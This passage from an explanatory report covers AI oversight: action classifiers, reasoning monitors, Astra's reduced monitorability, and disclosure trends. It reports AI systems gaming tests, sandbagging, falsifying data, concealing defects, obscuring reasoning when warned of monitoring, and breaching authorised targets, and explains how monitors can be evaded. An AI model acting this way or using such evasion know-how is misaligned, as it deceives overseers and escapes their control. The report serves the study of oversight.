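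Training could then reinforce the problem, because developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. An agent might also learn which faults people tend to miss. In Anthropic's test, a developer who counted approvals as successes would have rewarded 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

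The evidence for these claims is strong for lapses of attention but weaker for loss of skill. Much of the evidence on skill comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and doesn't separate the effect of overseeing AI from the effect of doing less of the work themselves. These effects are also hard to separate with coding agents, because the user is also the overseer. A convincing test would follow the same overseers for months and regularly plant errors for them to find.

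Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility. The evidence from chatbots is mixed. OpenAI's sycophantic update fits the idea, but Sharma and colleagues' test with a preference model did not support it. Neither case involved people approving an agent's actions.

The paper proposes six kinds of remedy:

| Kind of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | People record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
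| Fewer and better decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together |
| Monitoring the overseers | The employer plants known errors and sees who catches them |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | People take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work |

Anthropic's test was in effect a large version of the planted-error exercise. An employer could use the same method to decide when a reviewer needs a break. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

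Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's data suggests that users do adapt, by interrupting agents instead of approving each action, but it can't show whether they catch as many mistakes that way.

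Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that people need time and attention to use these tools, and that explanations can be wrong or make users too trusting. Better screen design also won't help reviewers whose employer rewards them only for how much work they approve.

The most ambitious objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once agents are well aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want. The paper argues that nobody has shown agents can become this reliable, and that different people want conflicting things from them. Developers who train agents on people's preferences also can't assume that those preferences favor careful oversight.

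The biggest problem with the remedies is their cost, since breaks, exercises and second reviewers all take up paid working time. The paper also cites early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. It lists automated checks as a supplement to human review, but a company trying to save money may well use them instead of human reviewers.

### Who oversees the automatic check?

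Whether the automatic check replaces human oversight depends on how people manage it. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, which explains how to work out what a command really does and whether the user has authorised it. Customers can change which systems count as trusted, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. By default, only the project the user is working on counts as trusted, and there are more than 20 rules for blocking actions. An administrator can also turn the check off for a whole organisation.

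People still oversee the agent under this arrangement, but many of them now work for the vendor. Anthropic's staff study what the check misses and revise it, as they did after Apollo's attacks. Each revision can protect every customer, whereas a programmer who spots a dangerous command while approving individual actions protects one project. The check also adds oversight for users who had switched off approval requests altogether, and it suspends their broadest permission rules while it is on.

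But the vendor knows less about a customer's work than the customer does. The early misses mostly depended on what a user had meant, which the user could have clarified immediately. A mistake in the shared instructions can also affect every customer at once. The classifier is itself a Claude model, so it may miss some of the same problems the agent does, though hiding the agent's explanations from it reduces one source of shared error.

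The vendor's incentives are mixed too. Anthropic loses business if Claude destroys customers' data, but it earns more when Claude does more work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work they review, and a vendor that supplies both the agent and the check doesn't meet that standard. The market access rule made brokers answer to a regulator for the software that checked their orders, whereas Anthropic commissioned the tests of its own check and decided which results to publish.

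Customers can keep some of this oversight by writing their own blocking rules, giving the agent access only to what it needs, and regularly reviewing a sample of the actions the check allowed. A company that does none of this and never looks at the results has handed its oversight of individual actions to Anthropic.

### Companies that kept or restored human approval

Many companies were cautious about agents from the start. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, and 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, according to Fortune (2025). Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both sell AI services, sponsored the survey.

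In the summer of 2026, surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat suggested that companies were becoming more cautious again. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the results for organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% allowed agents to make some changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use) without human review, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%, with 32% already allowing it and 24% working toward it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

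This reversal may not reflect a change within companies, because each survey questioned a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Respondents with the final say on AI purchases made up a larger share of the August group, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the figure among them also fell, from 88% to 61%.

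The comparison also looks less reliable because use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools supposedly rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in ways the survey didn't measure. In the June survey, reprinted by Machine Learning Times, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes was about two-thirds. The share therefore rose before it fell, although the June survey may have included companies that didn't use agents.

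The reason for any change is also unclear. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test agents before release said that at least one agent had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. According to the headline of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, on the July survey, companies that had suffered from a bad evaluation were the most likely to remove people from the loop, though such failures could easily make a company more careful.

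The consulting firm KPMG surveys executives at large US companies every quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, 61% said they would require human oversight of agents, up from 45% three months earlier (KPMG, 2025). In the results for the third quarter of 2026, published that September, the share building, testing or using agents had risen from 53% to 62% over the previous quarter, while 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions on its own.

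It is less clear whether those limits were spreading. Cybersecurity Dive reported a figure of 43% from a KPMG survey earlier in 2026. If both surveys covered about 200 US executives, as KPMG's did that spring, the rise from 43% to 49% could easily be due to chance.

Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports a much larger rise in KPMG's separate survey of technology companies, where the share barring autonomous decisions in high-risk uses went from 22% to 67% in one quarter. KPMG surveyed 100 technology leaders in the spring. In samples of that size, chance alone wouldn't produce such a jump, but a change in the question or in who answered it might. In its September summary, KPMG says that technology companies are setting clear safeguards around higher-risk uses, but it gives no percentage, and its June report on the sector doesn't include the 22%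 figure.

Even companies that keep people involved often don't want them to approve every step. In KPMG's second-quarter *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 52% of 204 executives chose having a person check an agent's results without overseeing each action or decision, making it the most common safeguard. This is close to what Anthropic recommends for ordinary work. Checking results also requires people who can tell good ones from bad, and 43% of the executives named human oversight skills as one of the biggest challenges in using agents, as did 67% in the technology edition of the survey.

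Executives still expect agents to become more independent. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of the leaders surveyed expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Such forecasts don't show how much of the agents' activity those people will be able to see or stop.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* suggests that companies don't all adopt AI in the same sequence. Two of the researchers had previously described its adoption in software engineering as a progression through five levels. After interviews with 18 practitioners in fields from banking to defence, they and their colleagues abandoned that single progression, because companies combined different amounts of agent authority with different kinds of human oversight. They now propose that problems arise when an agent's authority outgrows the checks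 that support it, and that too many checks on a limited agent cause needless delay. They haven't yet tested this idea on a larger sample.

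## How readable models' reasoning is, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's automatic check ignores an agent's explanations and judges only what the agent is about to do. Other checks read the agent's reasoning about what to do. Models wrote much less of this reasoning before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train models to do this because it makes them better at hard problems, but it also gave people a way to see how a model had reached its answer. In this respect, language models became less opaque while recommender systems became more opaque.

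Customers gained less from this than developers did. OpenAI showed them a summary of o1-preview's reasoning and kept the raw text private, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek let users read the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company hid the text mainly to protect it from pressure in training, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. A company that shows raw reasoning to customers has to make sure it contains nothing offensive or dangerous, and a model that learns to tidy up its reasoning may also learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. Hiding the reasoning from customers may therefore have kept it more useful to OpenAI for monitoring.

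### Why written reasoning helps a monitor

A coding agent asked to make a program pass a set of tests could cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The finished code may look plausible, but the agent's reasoning may contain the plan to cheat. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a second model that read the agent's reasoning could be far better at catching such cheating than one that saw only actions and results. The second model, GPT-4o, was weaker than the one it monitored, which is encouraging because people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

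Training that rewards only a model's final answer puts little pressure on the model to keep a plan out of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that such training shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through its contribution to a good answer. The reasoning can therefore reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

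The paper, whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called this an opportunity for safety but warned that it was fragile, and that monitors would miss some misbehaviour even while it lasted. In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why monitoring worked, both of which weakened within a year. Models had to write out their reasoning to solve difficult tasks, and they were bad at keeping information out of that text even when told to.

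### Five conditions for monitoring

Davies and Bearman (2026) set out five conditions that must hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, and propose what developers should disclose about each. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published their report, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, in November.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers should disclose |
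|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to for complex tasks | It reasons in internal numerical states instead | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read the text | The text drifts into compressed shorthand | A readability score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects how the model reached its answer | The model invents a justification afterwards | Results from several tests of faithfulness |
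| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or a plausible excuse misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes |
| Reading the text adds something to watching actions | The text becomes too thin to help | How much better monitors do with the text than without it |

If an early condition fails, the later ones hardly matter, since even a perfect monitor can't read text the model never wrote. The third condition is probably the hardest to check. One test adds a hint to a question, such as "I think the answer is C". If the model changes its answer to C without mentioning the hint, its reasoning left out something that influenced the answer. This test wouldn't detect a model that hides information in its choice of words. To check for that, researchers reword the reasoning and see whether the model does worse, which would suggest the exact wording mattered.

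The fifth condition could also fail because monitors became so good at judging actions that reading the model's reasoning added nothing. Losing the reasoning text would then matter much less.

Davies and Bearman compared these proposals with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish. All three companies fully reported how much the reasoning helps a monitor, and partly reported on the other four conditions. The companies used different tests, so nobody can use the published figures to rank their models.

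### Grading and shortening the text

Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model when its reasoning shows a plan to cheat can teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Developers therefore try not to grade the reasoning at all, but Anthropic has reported that it exposed some reasoning to grading by accident.

Pachocki says the rule is also becoming harder to follow. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to grade many of those messages, and the boundary between them and the private reasoning is becoming less clear.

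A model can also learn to obscure its reasoning when nobody grades that reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced an experiment in which a customer-support model learned from invented documents to conceal product defects. The documents also described a monitor that would read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down. The model's reasoning became harder to follow, even though the documents contained no examples of obscured reasoning.

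Developers also have an ordinary financial reason to shorten models' reasoning. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes computing power, so a developer can save money by rewarding correct answers that need less reasoning. Anwar and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, and scored its reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and readable it was. After 200 training steps, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of difficult science questions, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader test. The losses were modest, but they show that a developer can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor while trying only to cut costs.

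### Latent reasoning and recurrent depth

Latent reasoning goes further, because the model does some or all of its reasoning in internal numerical states without writing it out. Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, is one way to allow more of this.

An ordinary language model passes numbers through a stack of layers once per token, and each layer does a fixed amount of calculation. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the stack allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token.

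Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 three times. Each token then gets 40 + (3 × 20) = 100 layers of calculation instead of 60. If a problem takes 6,000 layers in sequence, the ordinary model must write about 100 tokens to solve it and the looped model about 60. If the looped model ran the same 20 layers 300 times, it could do all 6,000 before writing anything. Real models don't use their layers this neatly, but a few loops make written reasoning somewhat less necessary, and hundreds could make it optional.

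The technique can still save money even though it does more calculation per token, because reusing layers lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Competitors also find it harder to copy reasoning that a model never writes down. Developers therefore have two commercial reasons to use more loops, even if they have no wish to avoid oversight.

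### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

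Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues at OpenAI responded that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep its models' reasoning readable. Pachocki also wrote that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which is much closer to three loops in the example above than to 300. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* says that OpenAI disputed the original report, and Davies and Bearman note that the company never categorically confirmed the design. Limited use seems the most likely explanation, though outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of how limited it is.

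OpenAI released Astra on 3 September along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In it, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. The card mostly compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

For ordinary conditions, OpenAI used the kind of test it had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. A model does a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether it cheated. The score depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. The score is often the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

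Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none, which left the monitors with less evidence. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed, but in two kinds of test its reasoning was still a misleading or incomplete account of why it acted as it did. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions also did worse with Astra at most lengths.

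Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, Astra was worse than Sol at hiding a violation, which helps monitors today but is poor evidence that later models will be easy to catch.

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measured two abilities that could help a model avoid monitoring. The first is control over its own reasoning text. A user tells the model how to write its reasoning, for example in only lowercase letters, and the tester checks whether it complies. The second is solving problems without writing any reasoning. UK AISI measured this by the length of the maths competition problems the model could solve half the time.

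| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of problem solved without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The increase in the last row is large, but UK AISI said it may be overstated because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Neither ability proves that a model will hide anything. But as recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described poor control as reassuring, and Astra's results removed much of that reassurance.

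OpenAI then told Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. The monitors didn't reliably detect when Astra deliberately did badly on tests, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch this if Astra seriously tried it. In one test, mentioning a monitor made Astra's reasoning less informative. Monitors that also had access to Astra's actions did much better and caught nearly all the sabotage in several tests, although OpenAI's working system sometimes gave a serious case too low a priority.

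OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. When a task was hard enough to need written reasoning, a monitor that saw everything could tell what the model was doing. This limits the danger to tasks that Astra can do without writing its reasoning down. The danger will extend to harder tasks if later models can do those without written reasoning too.

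When UK AISI, an outside tester, used the ordinary customer connection to Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. A customer monitoring the model through these summaries could have had very little to read.

### Better behaved or harder to catch?

OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol and more likely to stay within the limits people set. In one test, both models used simulated tools to continue 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's agent Codex. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Another test was inspired by the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, when the usual safeguards were removed, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

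The first result depends partly on the monitor, because the number of flags reflects both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. This matters because Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the lower count would mean that the monitor missed more than half of the cases it would have caught with Sol. That seems unlikely for most of these cases, since deleting data or switching off a safeguard shows up in the model's actions, and monitors judged Astra's actions more accurately than Sol's. Astra probably does misbehave less often than Sol, though the difference may be smaller than the difference in flags.

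A larger problem is that Astra often seemed to recognise tests. The possibility of being tested came up in its reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, whereas Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

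UK AISI's results were less favourable. It gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra may have guessed that the environment was simulated, and nobody yet knows how much this affected its behaviour.

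### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI released Astra because it considered the model's alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional one. It also extended its monitoring from internal uses in which Astra works with tools to all such external uses.

That extension makes it harder to say whether oversight fell overall, because wider coverage can outweigh weaker detection in Manheim and Homewood's measure (coverage × detection × remediation). Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI previously monitored 20% of external use and caught 80% of the failures there, and now monitors all of it but catches only 60%. If it stops the same share of what it catches, its score has more than tripled. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed for this calculation. They also wouldn't cover failures that only the reasoning reveals, such as a model deliberately doing badly in safety research.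 For those failures, wider coverage can't fully make up for less informative reasoning.

In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it did not specify the limit. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", again without specifying a threshold. This second commitment covers safety in general as well as monitoring. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can advance, and thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at full speed for much longer.

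Davies and Bearman had hoped that disclosure would make a loss of monitorability embarrassing enough to prevent it. OpenAI's disclosure attracted criticism, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputation alone may not be enough. Still, because OpenAI published the results in the system card, critics could argue about a measured decline.

### Why did monitorability fall?

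Nobody has established why Astra controls its reasoning text so much better than earlier models. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes in the model's design are not the explanation. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, whereas earlier models' control did not. It was also correlated with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

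That correlation could have several explanations, such as a more capable model improving at both things or a change in training causing both. OpenAI's statement about design is specifically about control of the text. Recurrent depth lets a model do more before it writes, so it could have contributed to Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, even if it added little to that control.

Pachocki attributes the broader decline to three developments: reasoning is mixed with supervised communication, models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and models can do more without any reasoning. The last two are gains in ability, so if this explanation is right, monitoring will tend to get worse as models improve, even at a company that wants to preserve it. That would support the claim about drift more strongly than a training mistake would, because a company can correct a mistake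 in the next model. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the change in future models, and the result would help distinguish between these explanations.

Astra is probably the clearest example so far of a deployed AI model that is harder to oversee than its predecessor. OpenAI chose to release it, but there is no evidence that anyone there chose to make it harder to monitor. The change resembles drift in that respect, though this is a single comparison between two models from one company.

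### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models

Other companies have reported generally smaller changes in the same direction. Davies and Bearman say that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning slightly better than the earlier Mythos Preview when testers used the most effective instructions. The company's tests still found reasoning that didn't match what the model was doing, but less often in more powerful models.

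In October 2026, Google DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging" to monitor than past models. It also said the model's reasoning remained readable and informative, and that the model didn't obscure it spontaneously. After allowing for length, Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This is evidence against the idea that every gain in ability brings a jump like Astra's, although the companies used different methods, so their results can't be compared closely.

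### What experts told the UK institute

Four months before Astra's release, UK AISI described written reasoning as the most informative signal for monitoring and said it was under significant pressure. Its report, by Taylor and colleagues, drew on the 25 expert interviews mentioned earlier and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. These affect a model's reasoning, actions, internal calculations or communication with other AI systems. For example, most agents now store their memories as text that people can read, but future agents might store them as numbers.

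The large number of possible failures is less informative than it sounds, partly because the problems aren't independent. A more capable model may get better at both recognising tests and controlling its reasoning. Twenty independent problems with a 5% chance each would give about a 64% chance of at least one, but that calculation doesn't apply here. Losing one source of information also needn't end oversight if others still work. The institute's own ratings of how likely each problem is, and how much damage it would do, are more useful. They cover the period before AI fully automates AI research, and "likely" means a chance of 55% to 75%.

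Taylor, writing personally, called today's oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thought people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad. The report qualifies its warning with "absent intervention". It recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources, such as written reasoning, out of training so that developers can use them as an independent check. It also recommends tracking the properties that a safety argument depends on, because a developer may otherwise keep relying on an argument that was true only of an older model.

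The experts disagreed on several questions that affect how serious the problem is. UK AISI lists four examples:

- whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning
- whether monitoring and blocking actions will be enough to prevent harm
- whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave say much about its real behaviour
- whether a model trained to be open in tests will also be open in real use

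The second disagreement may matter most in practice. If watching a model's actions is enough, developers could lose the written reasoning and still prevent most harm. Otherwise, they need strong evidence that a model is well aligned before they release it, and written reasoning provides some of that evidence. The interviews can't settle these questions. People who agree to discuss risks to oversight may be more worried about them than other experts are.

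### Training monitorability back

In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues reported that extra training could restore monitorability. They reward reasoning that helps to predict the answer that follows it. The model answers the same question several times, and the reward for each attempt is

log (probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer after all the attempts' reasoning) ÷ length of the answer

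Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question with a one-token answer. The probability that it gives the first attempt's answer is 0.8 after that attempt's reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, the ratio of 0.8 to that average is about 2.9, and the reward is about 1.07. If the reasoning were filler, the answer would be equally likely after any of the four attempts' reasoning, so the ratio would be 1 and the reward would be zero.

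No monitor takes part in this training, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one. But the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code in which meaningless phrases predict its answers. To discourage this, a second part of the training penalises changes to the answers that follow from a given piece of reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had first made less informative:

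| How the reasoning had degraded | Result of the extra training |
|---|---|
| Rewards for shorter reasoning | Recovered 56% of the loss on science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length |
| Training to evade a monitor while cheating on coding tests | The monitor caught 37% of the cheating, up from 1%, with false alarms at 4% |
| Documents that taught a model to conceal defects | The monitor caught 93% of the deception, up from 40% |

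The last two models also misbehaved less often. Cheating fell from 86% to 27% of attempts, and the customer-support model denied defects in 25% of cases, down from 56%. According to the paper's summary, the method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability, but this is truer of some tests than others. On a set of maths competition problems, for example, the model trained for brevity regained only 24% of the monitorability it had lost.

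These experiments make it hard to argue that a loss of monitorability is always permanent, but they don't show that the method would work on a model like Astra. The researchers caused the problems deliberately in smaller models, and they haven't tested whether the improvement would survive further training. The method also didn't meaningfully reduce the model's control over its own reasoning, which is one of the main concerns about Astra. In one test on a model they hadn't damaged first, it also made the reasoning about twice as long. A company under pressure to save money would have to give up some of the savings from shorter reasoning.

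### Monitoring reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Latent reasoning may be easier to monitor than its critics fear. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov trained small models to reason either in text or in internal numerical states. They gave the models questions with a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, and counted a model as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer. Monitors had to detect this reliance without seeing what the model would have answered with no hint.

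The most consistent monitor was a probe, a simple program that looks for patterns in a model's internal states. It worked about as well for latent reasoning as for written reasoning. Reading the text helped in maths, where a model that relied on the hint often wrote calculations that didn't lead to its answer. It helped less with everyday questions, where many arguments can support the same answer. The researchers also translated the latent reasoning back into text and trained a monitor to read it. This closed the gap with the probe in maths but not on everyday questions.

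The result depends on conditions that may be hard to meet with a larger model. The models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and did only a few steps of reasoning. More importantly, the researchers trained the probe on labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to find. A probe trained to detect reliance on hints would probably miss a plan to delete a database, which a person reading the chain of thought could notice even if nobody had thought to look for it. Probes also became less reliable when Ferreira and colleagues tried them on a different set of everyday questions.

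OpenAI is working on monitors that combine written reasoning with a model's internal states. Taylor and colleagues consider such methods promising but not yet mature enough to replace what developers might lose. Anyone who receives the raw reasoning can read it, but probes can be used only by people with access to the model's internals. For a commercial model, that is usually just the developer, unless it agrees to give outside evaluators access.

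## Company commitments, incidents and law, 2023 to December 2026

For years, outsiders relied on developers to volunteer most information about AI models, including test results and accident reports. Since 2023, companies have published more in some years and less in others, and they have both dropped and adopted rules about when to slow down. Governments have begun to require some disclosures that used to be voluntary.

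### What companies publish about their models

The main long-term measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in October 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can use to build many products. The researchers check 100 items for each company's main model, such as whether the company published risk tests at release, and give one point for each adequate disclosure.

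| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average, these six companies | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported low scores for every company, ranging from 12 to 54. Six months later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same 100 items, but asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on what the researchers could find. Companies made new information public on about 17 items each. Some of it was minor, such as statements that a company had not used human workers to create training data, but several companies also revealed for the first time how much computing power they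 had used. A request from academics was enough to increase visibility, without an accident or a new law.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 55 new items, 36 adapted from old ones and only nine unchanged. Many of the new items were stricter. A company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

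The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and none got more than 32 points. The average for all companies fell by 17 points, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six, from 55 to 49. Roughly two-thirds of the overall drop therefore came from scoring a different set of companies, and the stricter items probably explain part of the rest.

The French company Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, an even larger drop than Meta's. IBM's rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in any edition, and that of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

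Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they could add facts the researchers couldn't find. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered their scores even where their practices hadn't changed.

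The best evidence of a real loss is that companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and the energy used in training, and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power. Neither company disclosed the same facts for its 2025 model. OpenAI had also described in some detail how it enforced its rules for users, but Wan and colleagues found much less about this in the system card for its later model o3. This last change matters most for oversight, because outsiders cannot judge whether enforcement works unless they know how the company does it.

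Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to withhold such facts. Copyright owners can use a list of training data against a company in court. Google told the researchers that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors. This is evidence of pressure to withhold information, but IBM faces some of the same pressure and earned every available point on data and computing power.

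Commercial pressure can also favour disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged 29. A bank that builds a model into its own service takes on some of the risk, so it has good reason to ask how the developer trained and tested the model. People using a free chatbot seldom ask, which helps to explain why disclosure was poor at several companies with very many users.

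### Late and missing safety reports

Some companies have also released models before, or without, publishing documents that would help outsiders judge them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter version of a system card, about three weeks later. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly promised to release such documents. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August.

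A late report can still help researchers, but by then people are already using the model, and the company has less reason to fix a problem that might have delayed the launch. OpenAI published Astra's system card with the model in September 2026, even though the card described a substantial loss of monitorability, so these cases don't show a steady decline.

Companies also now publish more about some subjects. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, describe Anthropic's reports on people who misused its models, one of which covered a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. They argue that companies should decide who needs a disclosure and what decision it should inform. A security team can use a detailed account of an attack, but a regulator also needs figures it can compare across companies.

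### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, because the company couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

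On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue.

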